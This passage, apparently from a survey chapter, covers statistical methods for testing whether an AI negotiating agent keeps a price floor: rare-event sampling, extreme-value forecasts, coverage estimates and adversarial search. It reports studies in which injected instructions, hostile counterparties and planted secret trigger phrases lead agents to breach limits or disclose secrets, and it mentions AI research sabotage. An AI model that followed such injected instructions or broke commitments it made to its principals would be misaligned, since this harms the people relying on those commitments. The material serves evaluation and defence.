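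Testers can also apply splitting to half-written replies. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have the original model start many replies and pause every few words. At each pause, they group the drafts by how they are developing and give each group about the same number of continuations. If a group carries 1% of the total weight and gets 100 continuations, each continuation carries 0.01%. The estimated probability of the event is the total weight of the finished replies in which it occurs. Because every word comes from the original model and each group keeps its weight, the estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups.

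However, precision depends on how well the groups are chosen. Liu and colleagues estimated a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ that a 33-million-parameter story model would continue one opening in a toxic way. With 14,336 samples, plain sampling would give an estimate of zero about 84% of the time. Grouping drafts first by the model's activations and later by a toxicity score reduced that to 3%. But this only roughly halved the number of samples needed, and the standard deviation between runs was larger than the probability. With the toxicity score alone, the method did worse than plain sampling, because early drafts contain little that the score can detect.

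The researchers also tested harmful requests on two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For three categories of request on the Llama model, harmful replies had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. With 1,024 samples, the average estimate for these categories was off by 14% to 26%, while the steering method of Angell and colleagues was off by 31% to 129%.

Weighted ensembles also work better when the definition of a violation changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, so that more stories counted as toxic, and reused the old samples. The proposal methods underestimated the new probability by about 60%, because they had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. Weighted ensembles that used activations stayed within about 2% of it. A shop's tester could have the same problem if they searched for prices below $40 and later realised that a $45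 sale with a $10 voucher is also a violation.

### Extreme-value forecasting

A tester can also measure how close each sampled message comes to causing a violation and extrapolate from the worst ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. For the selling agent this is *a*(*x*). Their method turns each probability into a score

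*ψ* = −log(−log *a*(*x*))

and assumes that the score of the worst message in *n* rises in a straight line with log *n*. This is how the largest values behave for the many distributions whose maximum tends towards a Gumbel distribution, one of the three standard forms in extreme-value theory. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it.

Suppose the shop's tester tries 1,000 low offers. The highest acceptance probability is 1 in 10,000. The tenth highest is 1 in a million, which is roughly the highest we would expect among 100 offers. Going from 100 offers to 1,000 therefore shrinks the base-10 logarithm of the highest probability by a third, from −6 to −4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in offers.

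| Number of messages | Acceptance probability of the worst one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The tester may well have seen no violations. Measuring such small probabilities by repeating tests would take far more runs than the estimation method saves, but a tester who can see the model's word probabilities can often calculate the chance of a violation directly. If the agent accepts offers with a fixed command, one pass through the network gives the probability of that command. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence this way.

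The researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and tested two Claude models and their base versions on these queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within one order of magnitude in 86% of misuse cases. Over all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the rest must have missed by more than three on average. The method underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

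Angell and colleagues combined a forecast of this kind with their importance sampling. If a share *F* of situations has an acceptance probability no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* situations exceeds that threshold is 1 − *F*ⁿ. If one message in 100,000 is dangerous, 100,000 deals have a 63% chance of including at least one dangerous message. Angell and colleagues estimated *F* from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the risk in the other 70% fairly well.

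Such forecasts work only if the sample has reached the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. With only ten points, chance can strongly affect the forecast, and the worst messages sampled may differ in kind from the worst possible ones. In an extreme case, an owner trains the agent to accept any offer containing a secret phrase. Messages without the phrase can all have tiny acceptance probabilities that fit a straight line, but extending that line would not predict the jump to nearly 100% when the phrase appears.

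### The errors to fear most

An overestimate may lead the shop to retrain an agent that was good enough, or to lose the café's business. An underestimate leaves the café paying $40 for lamps that others get for less, with no reason to investigate. A tester acting for anyone who relies on the commitment should therefore worry more about underestimates. Parulekar and Liu found that splitting generally did better when errors in both directions were about equally bad, but that quadratic logit decomposition did better when underestimates were much worse, because it tended to overestimate. That tendency is useful but not guaranteed, since another policy's activations might make the same method underestimate.

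An estimate of exactly zero is an obvious sign that the method may have missed the violations. A small positive estimate with a narrow error margin is more dangerous because it looks reliable. In the bereavement example, all 15 violations had the same weight, so the estimate looked stable. Testers commonly check the effective sample size, which falls when a few heavy weights dominate the estimate. But Yang and colleagues point out that it reflects only the violations in the sample, so it can stay high even when the proposal misses an entire class of violations.

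Plain sampling is less precise but doesn't have this weakness. Its upper limit holds whatever causes the violations, provided the draws are independent and come from *D*. In the bereavement example, the 1,500 other messages are a plain sample of messages that don't mention a bereavement. If none of them leads to a violation, the rule of three puts the limit for such messages at 0.2%. That is 2,000 times the overall estimate of one in a million, and to accept the lower figure, the tester has to assume that nothing else causes violations. A tester can narrow the gap by adding plain tests or by trying proposals built on different suspicions.

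Even a perfect estimate of the violation rate applies only to the distribution of messages it assumes. With importance sampling, the tester can reuse the same runs for a different distribution by changing the weights. If the agent violates its commitment in response to 1% of messages that mention a bereavement, and never otherwise, the violation rate is one in a million when one message in 10,000 mentions a bereavement, and one in 10,000 when one message in 100 does. For a buyer who mentions a bereavement in every message, the rate is 1%.

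## How can testers measure what they have not tried?

In the bereavement example, the tester missed nine tenths of the violations because they came from messages the tester hadn't thought to try. Coverage measures which kinds of situation the tests have included, whether or not the agent behaved well in them, so it is separate from the violation rate.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose the lamp shop's tester draws 3,000 messages from *D* and sorts them by the reason the customer gives for wanting a discount. Some reasons, such as a tight budget, come up hundreds of times, and 30 reasons come up exactly once. If *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next message is of a new kind is

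*f*₁/*n* = 30/3,000 = 1%

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the estimate while working on the Enigma code during the Second World War. We can see why it works by removing one message from the sample and checking whether its reason appears among the other 2,999. The reason is missing only if it is one of the 30 that occurred once. Because the draws are independent, any of the 3,000 messages was equally likely to come last, so the last message had about a 1% chance of giving a new reason.

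The estimate is rough at this sample size. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/*n*, which for 3,000 tests still allows a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) adds (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/*δ*)/*n*) to the estimate to get an upper limit that holds for any distribution with confidence 1 − *δ*. At 95% confidence, this adds 9.2 points, so the tester can claim only that the chance of a new reason is below about 10%.

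### What counts as a new kind

The estimate depends heavily on how finely the tester sorts. For 3,000 different messages, it is 100% if every distinct wording counts as its own kind, but zero if the tester distinguishes only offers above and below $40. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows the effect on 3,211 failed runs of teams of language models. A random 50 runs included every broad category of failure but only 81% of the 26 finest categories. Finding 99% of those took 2,000 runs. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted data from wearable motion sensors into 14 kinds by activity, then into 78 by adding tilt and intensity. With even finer sorting, kinds with fewer than five examples accounted for about 95% of the probability.

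A tester therefore needs a reason for where to draw the lines between kinds of failure. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, suggest a practical rule that counts a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it. Their method estimates the chance that the next run will show a new kind of failure, and the tester can check that estimate after every run and stop once it is low enough.

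The method works like a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10%. With one possible bet size, each run without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.05, and each run with one multiplies it by 0.55. If the chance is exactly 10%, the money stays level on average (0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1), and if it is higher, the money shrinks on average. In both cases, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the money reaches $20, the tester can therefore stop and claim with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, because early runs turn up many new kinds of failure and a gambler who started at once would lose nearly everything.

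Li and colleagues tried this method on 4,961 real sessions with coding agents, after using a language model to help sort the failures into 538 kinds. Bringing the limit below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. When a cheaper model labelled the sessions and a better model checked a random tenth of them, the better model made only 896 checks, but the number of sessions needed rose to 8,943. They point out that the method also gives a trivial failure the same weight as a ruinous one.

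### When the tester adapts the search

Böhme applied the Good–Turing estimate to software testing by treating each path through a program as a species and each test input as a caught animal. The test inputs came from a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs to an image library, the fuzzer had followed 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later, it was about 0.8 in a million.

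No input had crashed the library, so any input that could crash it belonged to a kind not yet seen. The chance of a crash therefore could not exceed the chance of a new kind. This limit is valid but loose. For independent draws, the rule of three would put the crash rate below 1 in 21 million after the first 12 hours. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't help a tester who only wants the violation rate, but it is useful for judging whether more tests of the same sort would still find anything new.

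But the fuzzer's draws weren't independent, since it kept the inputs that had reached new paths and altered those further. Böhme found in 2018 that the estimates held up reasonably well anyway. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, however, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk when the search adapts, and that reducing the risk to the estimated level may take orders of magnitude more testing. Good–Turing assumes that any test could have come last, but in an adaptive search later tests are more likely to find a given error than earlier ones were.

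The lamp shop's tester would make the same mistake by noticing that sad stories make the agent waver and then writing more of them. Li and colleagues' method can correct for this with the same weights as importance sampling. It requires knowing how much more likely the new procedure made each message, which a person improvising messages doesn't know.

Good–Turing can also overestimate when one test covers many things at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program whose first run passes through 23 blocks of code. All 23 have now appeared exactly once, so the formula returns a "probability" of 23. They instead count the tests that contain at least one block seen only once. On eight real programs, this cut the median error to a fifth. A shop that records several features of each message should likewise count the messages that contain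 at least one feature seen only once.

### Combinations of attributes

A tester can list kinds of situation in advance instead of waiting for them to turn up. If the tester describes a message by ten attributes, such as price, tone, reason, number of lamps and stage of the conversation, and gives each attribute ten levels, there are 10¹⁰ possible situations. Combinatorial testing requires only that every pair of levels from two different attributes occur together in some test. Any two attributes have 100 such pairs, and each test covers one of them, so the tester needs at least 100 tests. The total stays low because each test also covers one pair for every other two attributes. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, mention a tool that needs 180 tests to cover all pairs among 20 attributes with ten levels each. Covering every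 combination of levels among any *t* attributes takes at least 10ᵗ tests.

Testing all pairs is enough only if failures depend on no more than two attributes. Kuhn and colleagues collected evidence on how many conditions it takes to trigger a failure. Of 342 medical device recalls, 109 had sufficiently detailed reports. Tests of all pairs would have detected 97% of the flaws in those 109, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions. In an early web browser and an early web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. But tests of all pairs found only about half of the bugs in two components of NASA's planning software for a spacecraft. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, guidance from the US standards institute NIST, recommends covering all combinations of four to six attributes. If each attribute has ten levels, six-way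 coverage takes at least a million tests, which would cost $10,000 at one cent per run.

There is good reason to doubt that this carries over to a selling agent. The evidence comes from conventional programs, in which programmers write explicit conditions on a few variables. A neural network computes its reply from all the words together, and nothing in its design prevents a failure from depending on more than six attributes. *TestifAI* (2026) still lists as an assumption of the method that most failures involve few factors. It describes earlier uses in deep learning as attempts to vary the test inputs, without modeling how the factors interact. A negotiation is also a complex sequence of events, and Kuhn and colleagues restrict their claim to software that doesn't depend on such sequences and to variables with few values.

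The list of attributes is also a weakness. A secret phrase planted by the owner would trigger the violation on its own, but no tester would have that phrase on the list. A test with one angry message also counts as covering anger, although customers can express anger in countless wordings.

### Covering by distance

A tester could drop the categories if the agent behaved similarly in similar situations. Suppose each attribute runs from 0 to 1, and the distance between two situations is the largest difference in any attribute. Suppose also that the acceptance probability *a*(*x*) changes by at most 10 percentage points per unit of distance. If it is at most 0.5% at a tested point, then at any situation within 0.05 of that point it is at most

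0.5% + 10% × 0.05 = 1%

Ten evenly spaced values per attribute put every situation within 0.05 of a tested point. If all the tested points pass, the tester has a uniform guarantee of 1%. The covering number is the smallest number of points needed to put every situation within a given distance of at least one of them. Here it is 10 for one attribute, 1,000 for three and 10 billion for ten.

Real messages don't fill the whole space of possible messages, so a tester may need fewer tests than covering that space would take. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) extends the Good–Turing estimator to distances. The share of tests with no other test within distance *r* estimates the chance that the next situation lies further than *r* from everything tested. If 300 of 3,000 messages are isolated, the estimate is 10%, with a typical error of at most 4.8 percentage points.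 In the worst case, the guarantees for predicting this share before testing weaken exponentially with the number of dimensions, but Maurer argues that real data often vary in far fewer ways than their format allows.

The harder problem is defining distance between texts so that the agent's behaviour changes slowly with it. Counting changed characters fails because "$39" and "$49" differ by one character, yet the agent has to refuse the first offer and may accept the second. A distance based on meaning would treat rewordings of a request as neighbours, but in the rewording test by Angell and colleagues, one rewording raised the probability of a harmful reply from almost zero to 28%. A guarantee for that model would have to allow a jump of 28 percentage points between neighbours, so a perfect result at one wording would show almost nothing about the next. This result comes from one request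 to one model and doesn't show that such jumps are common, but it does mean a tester needs evidence about the particular policy before assuming slow change.

### Coverage inside the network

With white-box access, testers can measure how much of a network their tests have exercised. Software testers often measure the share of a program's lines that their tests execute, but this is useless for a network, which runs the same lines on every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test pushes above a set activation level. In its experiments, ten random inputs executed 100% of the code but never reached more than 34% neuron coverage.

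Neuron coverage has done poorly at pointing to errors in language models. It tracks which neurons become active in testing, because one that never did might do something unexpected later. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of the measure on models including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA in *Antidote or Placebo?*. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise, so most of the increase came from novelty alone. Using coverage to guide test generation produced only a few percent more inputs that fooled the model. The measures were better at distinguishing varied sets of tests from repetitive ones, giving the expected result in 26 of 33 configurations for one type of variety and 30 of 33 for another.

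Model size is another obstacle. *RACC* (2026) describes neuron-by-neuron measures as impractical for large language models, and instead measures coverage along a smaller number of directions in the model's activations, the kind researchers also use for steering. Even tests that activated every neuron would miss most combinations of neurons, and a planted exception could depend on neurons that ordinary messages activate separately but never together.

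An agent also includes ordinary code that passes messages to the model and acts on its replies. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the branches in this code that depend on the model's output. Existing tests fully covered only 14 of 98 branches that control the order of the agent's steps, and 15 of 30 that enforce a policy. A line that blocks orders below $40 would be in the second group. *AgentAssay* (2026) takes the geometric mean of five coverage measures, including the shares of the agent's tools and supported language models that the tests have used. An agent with 100% on four measures and 10% on the fifth scores 63%. This score can help a team compare two sets of tests, but it isn't a probability.

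### What the shop can claim

After 3,000 independent draws from *D* with no sale below $40 and 30 reasons that came up only once, the shop can estimate that about 1% of customers will give a reason that the tests didn't include, and it can be 95% confident that the share is below about 10%. It can't conclude that the agent is safe with the reasons that the tests did include. When a reason came up only once, one test without a violation lowers the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate for that reason only to 95%.

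The tester needs 299 clean tests per reason, or 59,800 in total, to get the limit below 1% for each of 200 reasons. For all 200 limits to hold together with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 165,000 clean tests, which cost $1,650 at one cent per run. These limits would still apply at Christmas if customers gave the same reasons in different proportions. But they assume that the messages within each reason keep coming from the same distribution, which may not hold because a buyer can choose the wording as well as the reason.

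## Why do these guarantees fail when the counterparty chooses the situation?

A violation rate is an average over the test distribution *D*, and it predicts what will happen as long as situations keep arriving the way they did in the tests. However low that rate is, a buyer who wants a lamp for $30 needs only one message that gets the agent to accept that price, and can send it every time.

### What an average leaves open

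Suppose a million different low offers can reach the lamp shop's agent, all equally likely under *D*, and the violation rate is at most 0.1%. The offers' acceptance probabilities then add up to at most 1,000. The agent could always accept 1,000 of the offers and always refuse the other 999,000 without exceeding the bound. Anyone who knows one of those 1,000 offers can get a lamp for less than $40 whenever they like.

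More generally, if the violation rate is at most *ε*, no single low offer can contribute more than *ε* to it:

*D*(*x*) × *a*(*x*) ≤ *ε*, so *a*(*x*) ≤ *ε*/*D*(*x*)

This limits the acceptance probability only for situations that are more likely than *ε*, and a particular fifty-word message is almost never that likely. In the example, *ε* would have to be below one in a million to rule out a single offer that the agent always accepts. Showing that every acceptance probability is at most 1% would take an *ε* of one in 100 million. That requires about 300 million tests without a violation, enough to test each of the million offers 300 times. With 10²⁰⁰ possible messages, no feasible amount of random testing would be enough.

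A violation rate of 0.1% can also come from an agent that accepts every low offer 0.1% of the time. A buyer gains nothing by choosing the message carefully against this agent, though sending many messages might still help. If the tester runs each situation only once, they can't distinguish this agent from one with 1,000 fatal weak spots, because each test fails with the same probability. The tester could tell them apart by rerunning failed offers, since a fatal weak spot fails every time, but this isn't possible if no test failed.

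### When the counterparty has partial control

Many counterparties can influence a situation without fully choosing it. Let *Q* be the distribution of situations that results from the counterparty's choices, and suppose no situation is more than *κ* times as likely under *Q* as under *D*. The violation rate the agent then faces is

Σ *Q*(*x*) *a*(*x*) ≤ Σ *κ* *D*(*x*) *a*(*x*) = *κ* × (violation rate under *D*)

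where *a*(*x*) again counts as zero for offers of $40 or more. The old bound therefore still holds after multiplication by *κ*.

| *κ* | Limit after 3,000 clean tests | Limit after 3 million clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 100% (empty) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Empty | 1% |
| 1 million | Empty | 100% (empty) |

A buyer does best to concentrate on the situations with the highest acceptance probabilities. With a limit of *κ*, the buyer can confine all deals to the worst 1/*κ* of situations, measured by their probability under *D*. In the example with a million offers and *κ* = 1,000, that share is exactly the 1,000 offers that the agent always accepts. Every deal then ends in a violation, so the violation rate reaches the bound of 100%.

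The condition comes from smoothed analysis, a branch of computer science that studies cases between the average and the worst. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) states it for a uniform *D* and writes *σ* for 1/*κ*. The results in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) extend to any known distribution. In both papers, the adversary can choose a new distribution after seeing everything that has happened so far. Even then, if the limit *κ* holds in every deal, *n* deals bring at most *n* × *κ* × *ε* violations on average.

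In practice, the size of *κ* matters. In the earlier example, one message in 10,000 mentions a bereavement, so a buyer who mentions one in every message has a *κ* of 10,000 just by choosing the topic. If the buyer chooses the exact text *x*, *κ* is 1/*D*(*x*), which is astronomically large for a fifty-word message.

In the original version of smoothed analysis, an adversary picks an input and random noise, such as measurement error, then changes it slightly, so the adversary can't choose exactly which bad input the system receives. A chat window adds no such noise, because the agent receives the buyer's message exactly as typed. A small *κ* therefore has to come from limits on what the buyer can send, such as a menu of ten reasons instead of free text.

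### How a buyer can shape the situation

The buyer controls every word of their own messages, but the policy's response also depends on the order of the offers. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026), language models negotiated the purchase of a car with ten terms, from price to color. Across 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price correlated weakly with how much either side cared about price and strongly with the first price either side proposed. The agents chose their own opening prices, so those prices may not have caused the difference. The result also concerns the price they agreed on, not whether an agent broke a limit.

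*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a buyer that learned to use the opening price. Before training, the model had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne, opened at $50 and paid the full $56. After training, it opened at $10. The seller replied that it couldn't go below $30, later asked for $35, and then sold for $30.

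The buyer also controls the timing, and can wait for the last message of a negotiation, a clearance sale, or the end of the tests. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that tests before certification can't by themselves limit the damage from an adversary who interferes only after the system passes. In the shop, such an adversary could be a supplier who edits the product description that the agent reads.

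Side information helps the buyer find situations that the tester didn't imagine. A buyer might know that the lamp has been discontinued, or that the shop's manager once promised a customer a refund, and build a message around that fact. If the policy is disclosed, the buyer can also check how the agent responds to any message.

A buyer's small influence over each message compounds over a long conversation. Suppose that at each turn the buyer can make a given message up to twice as likely as it was in the tests. After ten turns, a whole conversation can be up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely, which raises a 0.1% bound on the chance of failure above 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. The buyer also reads each reply before choosing the next message and can drop an approach that is failing.

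Finally, every copy of the policy has the same weaknesses, whereas human sales clerks have different ones. At a violation rate of 0.1%, 10,000 ordinary deals produce about ten violations, which cost the shop about $100 if each loses $10. If one buyer posts a message online that always causes a violation, 10,000 deals could cost the shop $100,000.

### When is breaking the floor worth a try?

The shop announced its floor so that buyers wouldn't haggle. Whether this works depends on what a buyer expects to gain from trying to break it. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *G* the gain from success and *c* the cost of the attempt. A self-interested buyer tries if

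*q* × *G* > *c*

and the floor deters the buyer only if *q* is below *c*/*G*. Suppose a successful attempt gets the lamp for $30, so *G* is $10. A failed attempt costs only the effort, because the buyer can still pay $40 afterwards.

Now take an agent that refuses 99.9% of low offers drawn from *D*. It looks nearly perfect, and yet it deters only one of these three buyers:

| Buyer | Chance of success | Expected gain | Cost of an attempt | Worth trying? |
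|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person typing an ordinary low offer | 0.1% | 1 cent | $1 | No |
| A program sending ordinary low offers | 0.1% | 1 cent | 0.2 cents | Yes |
| A person with a message that works nine times in ten | 90% | $9 | $1 | Yes |

The program needs an average of 1,000 messages, costing $2 in total, to get a lamp for $10 less. To make this unprofitable, the shop has to bring the violation rate below 0.02%, which it can confirm with 15,000 clean tests. The rate has to be lower when a violation is worth more. If the agent sold cars and a violation were worth $2,000, trying would be profitable at any rate above one in a million.

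More tests from *D* don't stop a buyer who has the special message, because the buyer's chance of success doesn't depend on how rare the message was in testing. The buyer also pays to find the message only once. If the search costs $200 and each use brings in $8 after accounting for the effort of typing, the buyer breaks even after 25 lamps, and a reseller may want more than that. Disclosing the policy also makes the search less risky, because the buyer can try messages on their own copy, where the shop never sees the failed attempts.

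*AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) argues that in regulated fields such as health and finance, any attack success rate above zero is unacceptable, because one leak can break the law. It contrasts the average-case evidence from benchmarks with worst-case guarantees, and says that access to private data should not depend on a language model's choices. Requiring a zero success rate suits medical records, which nobody can recall once they leak, but it is too strict for a lamp shop that loses $10 on a violation and may reasonably accept a few.

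### Experiments with hostile counterparties

Liu and colleagues tested agents on the reverse of the shop's commitment. Each buyer agent had a private budget and was not supposed to offer more than that amount. Sixteen versions of language models bargained with a seller played by the model Qwen3-30B over 128 products, usually four times each and for up to six rounds. The researchers varied one short paragraph in the seller's instructions. A begging seller pleaded desperately at every turn, an insulting seller used threats and harsh language, and an unyielding seller refused almost every offer. The table gives the share of negotiations in which the buyer offered more than its budget.

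| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0% | 0% | 1.37% | 1.95% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.20% | 0.59% | 2.15% | 4.88% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained to negotiate | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.20% | 1.17% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 10.35% | 7.81% | 18.95% | 36.72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.62% | 10.16% | 36.91% | 51.95% |

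A tester who tried only ordinary sellers would have seen one violation by Kimi-K2-Thinking in 512 negotiations and none by DeepSeek-V3.1. With the unyielding seller, Kimi-K2-Thinking committed 25 violations and DeepSeek-V3.1 committed ten. DeepSeek-V3.1's result with ordinary sellers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 512 negotiations covered only 128 products. The rule of three puts the upper limit on its violation rate at 0.6% if we count negotiations and 2.3% if we count products, and its rate with the unyielding seller lies between the two.

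The insulting seller and the unyielding seller each raised the rate of exceeding the budget for 14 of the 16 buyers, but the begging seller lowered it for nine and raised it for only four. A tester who expected begging to be the main danger would therefore have prepared for the wrong seller. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning never exceeded its budget, although a few hundred negotiations per seller are too few to rule out a rate of about half a percent.

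Liu and colleagues trained their 30-billion-parameter buyer with a penalty for exceeding its budget. With ordinary sellers, the rate at which it did so fell from about 10% to 0.1%. The benefit was smaller with the unyielding seller, which was not used in training. The trained buyer exceeded its budget about twelve times as often with that seller as with the ordinary one.

These sellers followed fixed instructions, and nobody adjusted them to find a particular buyer's weak spot. A counterparty that learns from experience could do more damage. The researchers trained their buyer in about 31,000 negotiations against the same seller, and they intercepted every reply in which the seller agreed to a price below its cost so that the buyer wouldn't learn to exploit such mistakes.

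*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) compares tactics more directly. In its benchmark, 17 open-weight models negotiate for a person over matters such as refunds, rents and used goods. Each of the 205 test situations has seven versions that differ only in the counterparty's tactic, for 1,435 negotiations per model. The model's instructions are the same in all seven, and a script fixes the counterparty's concessions. Four of the tactics change only the counterparty's language.

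An agent commits a breach if it agrees to terms beyond the person's limit, acts without a required approval or gives away confidential information. A negotiation counts as a success if the agent reaches the right outcome without a breach. With a cooperative counterparty, the models succeeded 38% of the time on average. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Tactic | What the counterparty does | Breaches | Successes |
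|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Hides an instruction to the agent in a message | +16 | −12 |
| Lowballing | Opens with an extreme offer and concedes slowly | +6 | −7 |
| Extraction | Asks for a secret on a pretext | +4 | −3 |
| Stonewalling | Falsely claims that its offer is final | +3 (may be chance) | −9 |
| False urgency | Pretends that an offer is about to expire | +1 (may be chance) | 0 |
| False authority | Invents a law or policy that caps the offer | 0 | +1 (may be chance) |

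The 16-point rise is better evidence about secrets and approvals than about price limits, because the injected instructions asked for identity details or told the agent to accept an offer, and many of the breaches were disclosures. Fifteen of the models made agreements beyond the person's limit in 1% to 6% of negotiations, and two very small models did so in 13% and 26%. In situations where the person tightened the limit at the third turn, 15% of the agreements reached after that were worse than the new limit allowed.

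A model's average success across tactics can also be much higher than its success against the one a counterparty chooses. In the benchmark, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in 50% of negotiations across all seven tactics, but in only 23% against stonewalling. Some of those failures were missed deals rather than broken rules. Injection was the most damaging tactic on average, but another tactic did more harm to nine of the 17 models. A counterparty who can run the disclosed policy can look for the tactic that works best on that model.

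### Where a violation rate still counts

Most customers aren't trying to cause a violation, and the violation rate is the right measure of accidental violations in deals with them. A weaker guarantee also holds if the probabilities of messages change by a limited amount. If no message becomes more than five times as likely during the Christmas rush as it was in the tests, a limit of one in a million rises to five in a million, and the shop doesn't need to test again.

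The same applies to counterparties with little control or little to gain. A buyer who can only pick one of ten equally common reasons from a menu, and otherwise sends typical offers, has a *κ* of 10. A buyer who would save 50 cents by getting a price below the floor won't spend a dollar's worth of time trying, however likely success is.

Worst-case results don't remove the need for such measurements. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) presents a proof that safeguards on a language model's output must fail on some inputs, but notes that this doesn't determine how often they fail on average, or how likely and how costly a successful attack is. The buyer's calculation depends on those quantities. Haghtalab and colleagues cite the simplex method for planning problems as a famous example of a misleading worst case. It always runs quickly in practice, although carefully constructed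 inputs make it take exponentially long. Constructing such inputs is hard enough to merit a research paper, and users of the method rarely have a reason to do it, whereas a buyer who saves $10 on every lamp has a reason to look for situations in which the agent fails.

A low average rate can also be enough when serious harm requires many violations. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses this argument for an AI system that might sabotage research. Occasional errors are tolerable if effective sabotage requires more bad actions than the system's error rate allows. The café that bought its lamps from the shop at $40 could reason the same way, since it may not mind if three other customers pay less but would mind if thousands did. The argument depends on the error rate staying low in use, which the sketch proposes to ensure by continuing to train the system. A shop that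 never updated its agent would not have this protection against a message that buyers keep reusing.

Some agents also hold their limits under pressure. In Zhang and colleagues' price negotiations, seven of 13 agents never committed a critical violation, such as accepting a deal beyond their own limit, in 1,800 episodes each. Those included 300 episodes against hard-bargaining "adversarial" partners, who got better prices from most agents than other partners did.

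Language models may also be poor adversaries for now. Cosentino and colleagues told some of their sellers which terms mattered most to the buyer, which should have helped them bargain. On a scale from 0 for walking away to 1 for the ideal deal, informed sellers scored 0.40 and uninformed ones 0.45, while buyers scored 0.72 against informed sellers and 0.65 against uninformed ones. The informed sellers understood what the buyers wanted and mostly gave it to them. But training can quickly make a model a stronger bargainer. In the deals it closed, the buyer built by Liu and colleagues captured 24% of the available savings before training and 84% afterwards, against the same seller.

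## How do testers search for situations that break a commitment?

A buyer looking for the message that works best on an agent is solving an optimisation problem, and a tester can work on the same problem beforehand. The tester chooses a score for how close the policy comes to a violation, then repeatedly changes the situation, runs the policy and keeps the changes that bring it closer to a violation. Multilevel splitting also uses such a score, but it has to track how probable each situation is, which is unnecessary when the tester only needs to find one violation.

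### One search on the lamp agent

Suppose the shop lists the lamp at $60. A scripted buyer haggles with the agent, and the tester records the margin, which is the lowest price per lamp the agent agreed to minus $40. A negative margin is a violation. The tester runs 20 different conversations, keeps the five with the lowest margins, and makes four copies of each, changing one detail in each copy. After running the copies, the tester keeps the five conversations with the lowest margins so far and repeats the process.

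| Round | Best conversation so far | Lowest price per lamp | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The buyer asks for a discount on one lamp | $52 | $12 |
| 1 | The buyer wants six lamps | $46 | $6 |
| 2 | The buyer also opens at $20 instead of $35 | $42 | $2 |
| 3 | No improvement | $42 | $2 |
| 4 | The buyer also asks for one price for the whole order, and gets $228 | $38 | −$2 |

This search took 100 conversations. Suppose one customer in 50 orders six lamps, one in 20 opens at $20 and one in 30 asks for a total, all independently. A tester sampling customers at random would need 30,000 conversations on average to get all three in the same conversation.

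The search worked because the margin shrank in steps. If the agent stopped at exactly $40 in every conversation, the margin would always be zero, and the tester couldn't tell which conversation came closest to a violation. A tester who can see the model's word probabilities could measure the probability that it accepts $39 instead, but one who sees only "sold" or "refused" would have no score to guide the search until a violation occurs.

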